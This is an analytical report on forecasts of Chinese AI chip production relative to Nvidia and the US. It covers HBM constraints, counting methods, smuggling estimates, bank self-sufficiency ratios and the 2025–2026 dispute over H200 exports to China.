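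The 2028 figure also depends heavily on the memory capacity of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, whose design is unsettled. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB per chip, while reports range from 192 GB to about 1,000 GB. At 1,000 GB, Nvidia's HBM would be enough for only about a quarter as many chips, and the gap in total computing power could fall from 100 times towards 25 times. The gap stays above 20 times within Epoch AI's own uncertainty ranges.

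Memory bandwidth is a better measure than arithmetic for decode, and by that measure Huawei's share with Chinese HBM is 1.4 percent in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028. But neither measure captures how well chips work together, and newer systems seem to have gained more from that than their peak speeds suggest. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times.

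#### Chinese HBM is not all Chinese memory

The 1 percent scenario leaves out the 950PR, whose slower memory probably also comes from China, so it likely understates what Huawei could produce without foreign memory. In Epoch AI's unit breakdown for 2026, 240,000 chips use Chinese HBM and 750,000 are 950PRs. Together they amount to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2 percent of Nvidia's output, four times the share from Chinese HBM alone. This total counts each 950PR as much as a 950DT, because H100-equivalents don't account for memory.

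#### What if Huawei smuggled ten times as much?

Epoch AI tests its conclusion by supposing that in 2028 Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese factories. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would total about 2.7 billion GB, some 90 times what Epoch AI's method implies for all HBM smuggling in 2025. At $15 per GB, it would cost more than $40 billion.

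Another assumption in the test is that SMIC could supply the processors. Huawei would need about 11 million Ascend 960s. Even if each used two dies no larger than the 950's, SMIC would have to devote about 46,000 wafers a month to them, assuming 50 working dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 80 percent. SemiAnalysis expects SMIC's total advanced capacity to be 80,000 wafers a month in 2027. The 960 probably needs more silicon than two such dies, because it has twice the 950's FP8 speed on the same process. Eleven percent is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a likely outcome.

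Epoch AI has only a rough calculation for 2030. If Chinese factories start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM, which Epoch AI considers optimistic, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That would be 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. Epoch AI assumed an FP4 speed of 16 PFLOPS for the Ascend 980, but Huawei now promises 28 PFLOPS, so the result may be too low for work that can use FP4.

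### How number formats turn 21 into 49

IFP measures output in B300-equivalents, using the total processing performance score from the export rules. An Ascend 910C scores a fifth as high as a B300, so IFP's 2026 range for Huawei of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents corresponds to roughly 310,000 to 800,000 Ascend 910Cs.

The range for 2026 comes from two sources that disagree about whether Huawei's output would rise or fall. The low end is from SemiAnalysis, which expected output to fall from 146,000 B300-equivalents in 2025 as foreign HBM ran out. The high end is from Bloomberg, which reported that output would grow from 95,000 in 2025.

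Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million chips converts to about 230,000 B300-equivalents, well above both. Much of the difference comes from the 950PR, without which Epoch AI's figure would be about 130,000.

IFP estimates American production from revenue, starting with the $154.7 billion that Nvidia earned from data centre chips in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Dividing by typical prices gives about 3.7 million chips, or 2.31 million B300-equivalents. Nvidia used 63 percent of TSMC's capacity for the packaging that nearly all American AI chips need, so IFP divides by 0.63 to include Google, Amazon, AMD and others. This gives 3.67 million B300-equivalents for 2025. For 2026, IFP assumes that the stock of Nvidia chips grows 2.3 times, which gives total US production of 6.89 million.

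IFP estimates China's total by averaging the two Huawei forecasts and adding 50% for other Chinese designers, which gives 167,000 B300-equivalents. It assumes that American buyers get three-quarters of American chips, or 5.17 million B300-equivalents. On these assumptions, the United States would obtain 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if no chips were exported or smuggled to China.

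Six weeks later, IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) gave the advantage as 21 to 49 times, using the same production estimates and changing only the number format.

| How performance is measured | B300 compared with 910C | US advantage over China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 3.3× | 21× |
| Total processing performance | 5× | 31× |
| FP4 on chips that support it | 10× | 49× |

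A B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. IFP counts all of Nvidia's chips and half of Google's, about 70 percent of American computing power, as able to use 4-bit numbers. Tripling that 70 percent raises total American computing power about 2.4 times, which accounts for the increase from 21 to 49.

At the end of 2025, the lower number better reflected how people used the chips. Industry experts told IFP that AI companies were not yet using Blackwell's extra FP4 speed to train models. The extra speed also does little for decode, because older chips can store a model's weights in FP4 and calculate in FP8, which saves just as much memory bandwidth.

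The figure of 49 is also too high because IFP assumed that Chinese chips can't use 4-bit numbers. The Ascend 950 can, at twice its FP8 speed. With Epoch AI's mix of chips for 2026, counting this 4-bit speed would reduce the advantage from 49 times to about 35.

### Huawei is not all of China

CFR and Epoch AI count only Huawei among Chinese designers and only Nvidia among American ones. CFR argues that including the others would widen the American lead. It estimates that in 2025, Google's chips would have added 34 percent to Nvidia's computing power, while Cambricon's would have added 12 percent to Huawei's if Cambricon had sold 300,000 of its best chips.

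Broadcom, which helps design Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is more than twice what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026.

But smaller Chinese designers also contribute computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts nine of them, led by Alibaba's T-Head, and their chips to date add 29 percent to Huawei's total. IFP uses a figure of 50 percent, from the research firm Bernstein. On IFP's numbers, including all designers multiplies China's output by 1.5 and America's by 1.6, so the ratio between the two countries changes only slightly.

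It matters far more whether a forecaster counts the chips a country makes or the chips it can use. The table starts from Epoch AI's 2026 estimates and changes what is counted, one step at a time. The second, third and fourth rows use IFP's assumptions. The last row assumes that China rents slightly more computing power abroad than it makes, as in ChinaTalk's estimate of the existing stock.

| What is counted in 2026 | US computing power compared with China's |
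|---|---|
| Nvidia's output and Huawei's output | 26× |
| All American and all Chinese designers' output | 28× |
| Chips that American buyers obtain and chips that China makes | 21× |
| The same, plus smuggled chips equal to 4% of US output | 10× |
| The same, plus chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | 6× |

The last two rows are illustrations rather than forecasts, because smuggling is hard to measure and the US government restricted overseas rentals in November. Still, forecasters who give figures as different as 26 and 6 may agree completely about how many chips Huawei will make.

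IFP derives its 4 percent from an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. If the same share of American output reached China in 2026, the country would receive 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than IFP expects all Chinese designers to produce. The American advantage would fall from 31 times to between 11 and 12 times.

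Licensed imports have mattered less so far. Nvidia's last reported quarter of China sales was enough to cover fewer than 90,000 H200s. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so that many would equal about a tenth of the computing power of all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November would add two-thirds as much computing power as those Huawei chips if Beijing let them in.

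### What China already has

Annual production is also a poor measure of the chips that Chinese companies already use. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that these companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That was about 14 percent of the world's total, much larger than China's share in any of the production models.

Chinese-made chips supplied only about a third of the total, or 904,000 of roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Legal imports supplied 460,000, smuggled chips 452,000 and rented chips abroad just over 1 million. ChinaTalk calls the rented share the most uncertain part of the calculation, and its figure of 36 percent is well above the 24 percent in IFP's October estimate. A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from the computing power required to train and run Chinese AI models and arrived at roughly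 the same total.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs data, estimates that about 10 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 is in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72 percent is in the United States. ChinaTalk's estimate for China is similar, at 9 percent, when rented chips are excluded. The American share also makes IFP's assumption that American buyers get three-quarters of American chips look reasonable.

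The estimate of smuggled chips could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It approaches the number from both ends of the trade:

- Indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI discounts these for false or failed cases, then scales them up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade. The median result is 530,000.
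- Journalists have also reported how many dealers sell banned chips inside China and how many chips they handle. Multiplying the two and adding chips that bypass dealers gives a median of 700,000.

The first method's result depends most on the detection rate. Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Satellite images offer a more direct way to check estimates of Chinese chip production. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, partly from cooling equipment, that one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 12 percent of the Huawei computing power in ChinaTalk's count. If analysts found several more sites of this size, they could test the production estimates without relying on leaks about yields or memory.

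China's share of the world's stock of AI chips will probably move quickly towards its share of new chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the 20 million that ChinaTalk gives for the entire stock early that year. Many of the chips China bought legally before 2025 will soon contribute very little computing power by comparison. China's share will then depend mostly on domestic production, smuggling and rentals.

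### Three models, but not three independent estimates

Because the models' numbers are so similar, readers may take them as confirming each other. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), a former White House official's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cites CFR's 17-fold gap in chip performance and then IFP's 1 to 2 percent, as evidence for separate points about quality and quantity. But IFP's percentage already includes the difference in quality, so multiplying the two figures would count that difference twice.

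The models also draw on many of the same sources. SemiAnalysis is the source for IFP's lower Huawei estimate and for Epoch AI's figures on the size of the HBM stockpile, CXMT's wafer numbers and the world's HBM capacity. CFR uses SemiAnalysis for some details of unreleased Nvidia chips. CFR and Epoch AI both rely on the companies' roadmaps. ChinaTalk takes its Huawei figures from Epoch AI, and both base part of their smuggling estimates on the CNAS study that IFP also uses.

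An error at SemiAnalysis would therefore affect several forecasts at once, but only a very large one would change the conclusion that Huawei's share is small. If CXMT made twice as much HBM in 2028 as SemiAnalysis expects, Huawei's share with Chinese HBM would rise from 1 percent to 2 percent. The shared sources are a bigger problem for determining whether Huawei's share is 2 percent or 5 percent, or whether it is rising.

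CFR also seems to have misread SemiAnalysis. CFR says the firm expected Huawei to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 AI chips in 2025 because of the HBM shortage. Patel and colleagues gave 805,000 for 2025 and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026, when they expected Huawei to depend on about 2 million HBM stacks from CXMT. CFR may have had another SemiAnalysis estimate in mind, but its numbers and explanation closely match the 2026 forecast.

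CFR describes 800,000 chips in 2025 as "double the highest public estimates", but SemiAnalysis had published almost the same number three months earlier, and Epoch AI later settled on 800,000 as well. This doesn't change CFR's arithmetic, but its "aggressive" result for 2025, 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power, is better read as its central estimate. For 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips is halfway between CFR's median assumption of 1 million and its high assumption of 2 million.

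## Investment banks' forecasts of self-sufficiency

Epoch AI and CFR expect Huawei to make only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Investment banks expect Chinese suppliers to meet most of China's demand for AI chips by 2030, or even all of it by 2028. Both can be right, because the banks usually divide one sum of money by another:

self-sufficiency ratio = value of the AI chips Chinese suppliers can deliver ÷ value of the AI chips Chinese buyers want

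Neither sum directly measures how fast the chips are, and neither includes what Nvidia sells to the rest of the world.

Morgan Stanley's self-sufficiency ratio is the easiest to reconstruct. According to Index.vn, the bank expected Chinese cloud companies to invest $130 billion in 2030 and to put 51 percent of it into AI chips and related infrastructure. That is about $66 billion, close to the bank's market forecast of $67 billion. It expected local suppliers to sell $51 billion of chips, or 76 percent of the forecast market.

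### The forecasts and their revisions

Bernstein, a research and brokerage firm, published an early forecast in a July 2025 report and later made a more optimistic one, which the forum user gotodistance summarised in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. *China's AI Accelerators* (2026), by Chan, Yu and colleagues at Morgan Stanley, repeated their earlier forecast that China's self-sufficiency ratio would reach 86 percent by 2030. Goldman Sachs followed in August 2026 with a forecast about wafers, which World Journal reported in *中國先進製程自給率 10年料增至66%*.

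| Bank | Published | Ratio | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | July 2025 | 55% in 2027, up from 17% in 2023 | |
| Bernstein | Late 2025 or early 2026 | 104% in 2028 | $91 billion ÷ $88 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | Before April 2026 | 76% in 2030, up from 33% in 2024 | $51 billion ÷ $67 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | April 2026 (restating an earlier view) | 86% in 2030 | $58 billion (implied) ÷ $67 billion |
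| Goldman Sachs | August 2026 | 66% in 2035, up from 8% in 2025 | 410,000 ÷ 619,000 wafers a month |

Bernstein's revision is smaller than it looks. The later forecast has local supply growing from $16 billion in 2025 to $19 billion in 2026, $39 billion in 2027 and $91 billion in 2028. Aigazine, a website that reports the same series, puts 2027 demand at $69 billion. Local supply would then meet 57 percent of demand that year, close to the figure Bernstein gave in July 2025. The 104 percent forecast for 2028 depends on local supply rising to 2.3 times its 2027 level. If that growth comes a year late, the 2028 ratio would be 44 percent.

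Bernstein and Morgan Stanley also disagree far more about the dollar value of local supply than their percentages suggest. Bernstein expects $91 billion in 2028, while Morgan Stanley expects only about $58 billion in 2030.

Goldman's forecast covers all chips at 7 nm and below, including those in phones and computers, not just AI chips. According to Caixin's *高盛：未来10年中国先进制程芯片供需缺口缩至34%* (2026), Goldman expects total demand for these wafers to grow 17 percent a year until 2035 and demand from AI servers to grow 42 percent a year. Its forecast of 619,000 wafers a month in 2035 implies total demand of about 129,000 a month in 2025. AI servers can't have accounted for more than about 14 percent of that, or they would need more than 619,000 a month by 2035. The 92 percent shortfall in 2025 was therefore largely a shortage of domestically made phone and computer chips, most of which China can still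 buy abroad.

If supply and demand both grew at steady rates, Chinese factories would meet about 22 percent of the wafer demand Goldman estimates for 2030. Morgan Stanley forecasts 86 percent for that year. Goldman's figure would be higher if SMIC added capacity early, as Goldman expects. A third Goldman ratio counts chips of every kind by number, so a cheap chip in a washing machine counts as much as an Ascend 950. According to Kim, Goldman puts China's self-sufficiency on that measure at about 70 percent as of June 2026.

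### Self-sufficient with 2 percent of the world's computing power

Suppose a country's chipmakers produce 4 million AI chips a year, each half as powerful as an H100, and sell them for $10,000 each. Foreign companies make 20 million chips, each as powerful as four H100s, and charge $40,000. With open trade, the country buys all of its own chips and 1.5 million foreign ones. Export controls then cut the foreign purchases to 100,000, and the foreign companies sell the rest elsewhere.

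| | Open trade | Export controls | Export controls, and local prices rise by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on local chips | $40 billion | $40 billion | $60 billion |
| Spending on foreign chips | $60 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Local share of spending | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| Computing power the country gains (H100-equivalents) | 8 million | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |
| Local chips' share of the world's new computing power | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

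The country's self-sufficiency ratio rises to 91 percent even though it makes no more chips than before, and the computing power it gains each year falls by 70 percent. Its buyers still want the other $56 billion of foreign chips that they can no longer get, and an analyst who counted that demand would keep the ratio at 40 percent.

Prices also affect the ratio. At the original prices, a local chip costs $20,000 per H100-equivalent and a foreign one $10,000. A dollar spent on either counts equally in the ratio, but it buys half as much computing power when spent on the local chip. When local suppliers raise their prices, the ratio rises even though buyers get no more computing power.

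Applying the same reasoning to Bernstein's forecast gives a similar result. At September 2026 prices, an H100-equivalent of computing power costs about $23,500 with Huawei's 950PR and $73,000 with its 950DT. The $91 billion of Chinese chips in Bernstein's forecast for 2028 would then amount to between 1.2 million and 3.9 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia will make roughly 100 million H100-equivalents that year, so Chinese suppliers could meet all domestic demand while producing 1 to 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. If Chinese chips provide twice as much computing power per dollar by 2028, the range becomes 2 to 8 percent.

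That is still above Epoch AI's figure of around 1 percent for Huawei if it uses only Chinese HBM. Part of the difference is that Bernstein counts every Chinese supplier and every kind of memory. But the upper end of the range would require many more chips than Epoch AI's memory estimates seem to allow, so the two forecasts may also differ on production.

China's market is small by Nvidia's standards, which makes self-sufficiency easier to reach. Bernstein's forecast of $88 billion for 2028 is little more than half of what Nvidia earned from data centre chips in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Bernstein still puts China's total computing power far below America's, at about 5 zettaFLOPS against 35, according to the news aggregator AllMind AI.

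Morgan Stanley's claims about performance also apply only to chips that Chinese companies can buy. Chan and colleagues estimate that Huawei's 950PR generates 1,464 tokens a second running DeepSeek R1, compared with 1,033 for Nvidia's H20 and 5,899 for the H200. At the prices they list, that is 171 tokens a second per $1,000 for the 950PR, 85 for the H20 and 197 for the H200. On those numbers, a Chinese cloud company that can't get H200s has a good reason to choose Huawei.

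The estimates are rough. Chan and colleagues calculated them mainly from hardware specifications, using a model they tuned to match one result that Nvidia had published for the H200. They left out Nvidia's newest systems, which they acknowledge are far ahead. Nvidia says its GB300 generates up to 50 times as many tokens per watt as the H200.

### How much do Chinese buyers want?

Bernstein's forecasts for 2025 show how quickly policy can change the self-sufficiency ratio. Before Washington halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, Bernstein expected Chinese demand for AI chips to reach $39.5 billion that year, with domestic suppliers meeting 37 percent of it. It estimated that the ban would cost Nvidia $16.8 billion, bring domestic suppliers only $1.5 billion in extra sales and leave $12.6 billion of demand unmet. Domestic suppliers' sales would have grown by only a tenth, but their share of actual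 sales would have risen to about 60 percent. Their share of demand, including the unmet part, would have been 41 percent.

Bernstein also forecast shares of China's AI chip market in 2026 with and without sales of Nvidia's H200. With H200 sales, it expected Nvidia to have 30 to 35 percent of the market and Huawei 45 to 48 percent, according to ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*. Without them, it expected Nvidia to have 8 percent and Huawei 55 to 60 percent. A decision in Washington or Beijing to block the H200 could thus raise Huawei's share by about ten points without any change in its factories.

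Even the ratio for 2025 is uncertain. ServerNews reports that Bernstein estimated the Chinese market that year at $20.4 billion. The market shares ServerNews lists imply that local suppliers had 58 percent of that, or about $12 billion. The forum summary also gives a share of 58 percent but puts local sales at $16 billion. Dividing these two sales figures by Bernstein's demand estimate of $37 billion gives ratios of 32 and 43 percent.

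Chinese suppliers can gain share of the domestic AI chip market even as it shrinks. TrendForce expects them to supply 90 percent of the market in 2026 and to ship at least 83 percent more high-end chips than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Combined with the article's 2025 shipment counts, those forecasts imply that the market will shrink from about 4 million chips to 3.3 million. TrendForce had warned in *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) that the gap between supply and demand for computing power was still widening.

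The largest disagreement about demand is between Morgan Stanley and Goldman. Goldman puts China's potential AI chip market in 2030 at $678 billion, ten times Morgan Stanley's $67 billion. The $58 billion of local supply that Morgan Stanley forecasts would cover 86 percent of the market it projects, but less than 9 percent of the market Goldman projects.

Goldman's number looks more like an estimate of need than a forecast of spending. It is more than five times what Morgan Stanley expects Chinese cloud companies to invest in 2030, including buildings and power. Running finished models accounts for about 70 percent of Goldman's total, and complex tasks by AI agents (programs that work through many steps on their own) account for about 90 percent of that, or $426 billion. An error in estimating how much computing power agents need, or how many people will pay for them, would therefore greatly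 change the total. A figure closer to Morgan Stanley's is better for forecasting chip sales, while Goldman's is more useful for judging how much more computing power Chinese companies might use if they could get it.

Morgan Stanley has since raised its own estimate. In *Raising China AI GPU TAM on recent geopolitical dynamics* (June 2026; "TAM" means total addressable market), it argued that tighter American rules on Chinese companies' overseas operations could create a new market for Chinese chips. Chinese companies that had planned to fill data centres in Malaysia with Nvidia chips, for example, might need Huawei's instead. The self-sufficiency ratio would then fall unless local suppliers could make the additional chips.

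### Yield, memory and prices

The banks' expectations of supply also change quickly. Goldman raised its forecast of Chinese chip industry investment in 2030 by 79 percent within a year, to $82 billion, according to El Cronista's *China le disputa a Estados Unidos los semiconductores*. The previous forecast must have been about $46 billion, which is what the industry invested in 2025, so Goldman had expected no growth by 2030.

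Poor yields limit Chinese supply far more than they raise its cost. Chan and colleagues assume that a wafer for the 950PR costs $12,000, holds 116 dies and has a yield of 30 percent. A working die therefore costs about $345, and the two in each chip cost $690. Halving the yield would add $690 to the cost of a chip that sold for about $8,600. Huawei could absorb that, but it would get only half as many working dies from each wafer. Morgan Stanley and Goldman both expect yields of around 50 percent by 2030. If yields were only 25 percent and the supply of dies limited output, the bank's original self-sufficiency ratio of 76 percent would drop to 38 percent.

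Memory gets less attention in these forecasts than it should. In July 2025 Bernstein named foundry capacity and advanced packaging as the probable bottlenecks. Two months later, Patel and colleagues argued that HBM was the main one. Chan and colleagues list three key risks at the start of their report: slower demand growth, earlier price competition, and export policy. Their cost table includes HBM3 at $200 per 16 GB, but a Chinese designer who can't legally buy HBM from Samsung or SK Hynix may not find any at that price.

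Goldman's memory forecast is hard to reconcile with Bernstein's forecast for AI chips. Goldman expects CXMT to meet 40 percent of China's HBM demand by 2028, according to Financial News' *China's 10-Year Semiconductor Self-Reliance Battle* (2026), while Bernstein expects Chinese suppliers to meet all of the demand for AI chips that year. Both could be right if many of the chips use slower memory or smuggled HBM. In December 2025, Morgan Stanley said Chinese designers were already relying on LPDDR, a slower memory, and 6 or 7 nm processes to secure enough production, according to Wallstreetcn's *Where are the opportunities for AI GPUs in China?* (2025). At the time, the bank expected self-sufficiency to reach 50 percent.

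Bernstein thought supply might overtake demand by 2027 and push prices down. In April 2026, Chan and colleagues reported that some suppliers were already cutting prices to gain market share. But by September, Huawei was charging a third more for the 950PR than the price in their table, because memory had become so expensive.

Price changes have a large effect on forecasts in dollars. The 1.5 million Huawei chips that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would be worth about $17 billion at Morgan Stanley's April prices, with Epoch AI's assumed $20,000 for the 950DT. At September's prices they would be worth $28 billion, more than the $19 billion Bernstein forecast for all Chinese suppliers that year. Huawei won't have sold all of its chips at September's prices, but a bank could still get local revenue right while being wrong by half about the number of chips. The self-sufficiency ratio rises when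 Chinese chips become more expensive relative to foreign ones, but doesn't change if the prices of all AI chips rise by the same proportion.

### What investors do with the forecasts

The banks use forecasts of AI chip demand to value shares for clients who are choosing which to buy. Goldman raised its target price for SMIC's Hong Kong shares from HK$73.1 to HK$83.5 in September 2025, citing the outlook for AI chips in China, according to SMM's *Goldman Sachs Raises SMIC Target Price by 14%* (2025). Chan and colleagues value a Cambricon share at 1,588 yuan if revenue grows 90 percent a year from 2025 to 2028. They value it at 3,000 yuan in an optimistic case, with growth above 120 percent and higher profit margins, and at 800 yuan in a pessimistic case, with growth below 60 percent.

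The banks also have a financial interest in the industry they forecast, since large banks trade shares for clients and earn fees when companies raise money. Morgan Stanley warns in its report that it does and seeks business with companies it covers, which could affect its objectivity. In the same report, it recommends buying Cambricon and Iluvatar, another Chinese chip designer, and estimates Cambricon's 2026 revenue at 49 percent above other analysts' average estimate. Bernstein rated Cambricon neutral in July 2025, but by 2026 expected it to outperform the market, along with SMIC, Hua Hong and several Chinese makers of chip tools.

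All three banks have raised their growth forecasts for the industry while recommending some of its shares. This is weak evidence of bias, because over the same period the United States tightened its export controls and Beijing pushed companies to buy Chinese chips. An impartial analyst would also have had good reason to expect higher local sales.

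## What officials, advocates and companies claim

Estimates of Huawei's output shape American policy. When President Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China, officials who supported the sale reportedly expected Huawei to make millions of AI chips, while opponents doubted that China could make many without foreign parts. Some of these people had intelligence or order books that outsiders can't see, but most also wanted a particular decision.

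### The H200 dispute

In June 2025, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress he expected Huawei to make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, but warned against "a false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). His testimony made the controls look effective while leaving room to ask for more of them.

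Six months later, White House officials rated Huawei much more highly. They reportedly judged that its CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72 and that Huawei could make "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, they considered options from exporting no AI chips to flooding the Chinese market to "overwhelm" Huawei, and settled on allowing exports of the H200.

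Bloomberg, the source of that account, had also reported that Huawei was preparing to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, so the officials' figure was several times Huawei's reported plan. The word "capable" may explain part of the gap. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascend chips in 2026 with unlimited HBM, so an official who counted processor dies and ignored memory could honestly have reached a few million. The number looks far too high as a forecast of actual production. The market research firm IDC counted only 572,000 Huawei AI chips of all types shipped in China in the first half of 2026, as Baptista and Pan report in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*.

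John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, challenged the White House's reasoning in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 December 2025. Moolenaar accepted that one CloudMatrix outperforms one NVL72 but pointed out that it needs more than five times as many chips. He argued that a country's total computing power matters more than the speed of any single system. He also cited the teardowns that found TSMC dies and Korean memory in the 910C, and doubted that China could make the chip at scale, "or even at all", without them.

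His main points hold up well, but some of his supporting evidence doesn't. He wrote that TSMC had made nearly 3 million "chips" for a Huawei shell company, but these were dies. He described a forthcoming "910D" as a step backward, citing an investment website, but Huawei's roadmap goes straight from the 910C to the 950. He also wrote that Huawei had been quick to present the 910C as a genuine competitor to Nvidia's chips, but in the headline of the Reuters article he cited, Huawei's chief executive says that the United States exaggerates the company's achievements.

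Moolenaar asked for a briefing on the evidence by 15 January 2026, the day the H200 rule appeared in the Federal Register. Financial Express reports that Kessler defended the rule that month, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require licences for AI chip exports and ban exports of the strongest chips to China, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill. The dispute therefore set the White House against much of Congress, including members of the president's own party.

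When Kessler returned to Congress on 14 July 2026, he said there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. FDD reports that he also said BIS had refused some orders and that buyers had to accept inspections, but did not say whether any inspections had taken place. Neither account mentions a new estimate of Huawei's output. The administration does not seem to have published a replacement for its estimate of "a few million" or explained how it reached that number.

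### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued since at least May 2025 that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Hopper GPUs are now dead to the Chinese market*). He expects Chinese companies to build AI with or without Nvidia. If they can't buy its chips, they will buy from Huawei, which can use the money to develop better ones. Their engineers will also learn Huawei's software instead of Nvidia's, and Huawei can later sell its chips and software together in other countries. On this view, selling China an older chip protects Nvidia's position while keeping the best chips out of China's reach.

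DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips and software. It gave early access to Huawei but not to Nvidia or AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Alibaba and Tencent offered V4 on their clouds within hours of its release, and demand reportedly pushed up the price of Huawei's 950PR chip by about 20 percent. Based on orders it already had, Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026.

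Once Chinese laboratories have rewritten their code and trained their engineers for domestic chips, they have less reason to return to Nvidia, even if the United States relaxes its controls. Huawei doesn't need to match Nvidia's output for this to happen, so estimates that it makes only a few percent as much computing power don't refute Huang's argument. But Beijing also presses developers to buy domestic chips, so DeepSeek's choice doesn't show how much of the shift American controls caused.

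### The case for controls

IFP disputed the argument for sales in October 2025, when Washington was considering a cut-down Blackwell chip for China. It argued that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so American chips would mostly go to buyers Huawei couldn't have served. It also argued that Beijing can reserve part of the market for Huawei, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure, so Huawei would have customers however many chips Nvidia sold.

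Feith, the former White House official, adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without facing comparable American controls. He concludes that Beijing wants self-reliance regardless of American policy, and that relaxing the controls would only subsidise it. The comparison shows that Chinese industrial policy can succeed without pressure from controls, but China might still have moved more slowly in AI chips if its companies had been able to keep buying from Nvidia.

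FDD argues that if imported H200s relieve the shortage at Chinese AI companies while Huawei and SMIC expand, Beijing gets more computing power now and still becomes self-sufficient later. Chinese companies would depend on American chips only as long as Beijing found it useful.

### Do imports replace Chinese chips or add to them?

The factual question behind the dispute is how much Chinese-made computing power goes unsold or unbuilt for each unit that China imports. This is the displacement rate:

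China's net gain = computing power imported × (1 − displacement rate)

The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong equal about two-thirds of Huawei's expected 2026 output in computing power. At a displacement rate of zero, China would gain all of that computing power and Huawei would lose no sales, while at a rate of 100 percent, China would gain nothing and its chipmakers would lose sales of the same amount of computing power.

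Bernstein's forecast for the 2025 ban on Nvidia's H20 implies that Chinese suppliers would gain 9 cents of sales for each dollar Nvidia lost, which is close to the bottom of that range.

#### Signs of a shortage

Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s by December 2025, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026). Between December and May, buyers and sellers applied for American licences for 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, almost four times as many as BIS approved, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

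These requests probably exaggerate demand. Buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need, and some may have requested chips from both American suppliers as alternatives. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists approvals of about 75,000 chips from each supplier for both Tencent and ByteDance. Some of the orders would have gone to Huawei if American chips had been unavailable.

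Prices are better evidence. In October 2026, a university's purchasing record listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). That is about $66,000, or 2.4 times the $27,000 reported for licensed sales. The asking price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China had roughly tripled in a year. Buyers would not pay so much more for a chip from 2024 if they could easily get enough Ascends to do the same work.

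Even Chinese state media report that China's supply of AI chips falls far short of its demand. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article, cites a Chinese research group's estimate that China supplied 6 percent of the world's AI chips by value in the first half of 2026 but accounted for 20 to 30 percent of demand. If Chinese suppliers had sold all their chips at home, they would have met 20 to 30 percent of domestic demand.

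Extra H200s would probably have displaced few sales of Huawei chips in 2026, because Huawei could sell nearly everything it made. The H200s would mostly have added to China's computing power.

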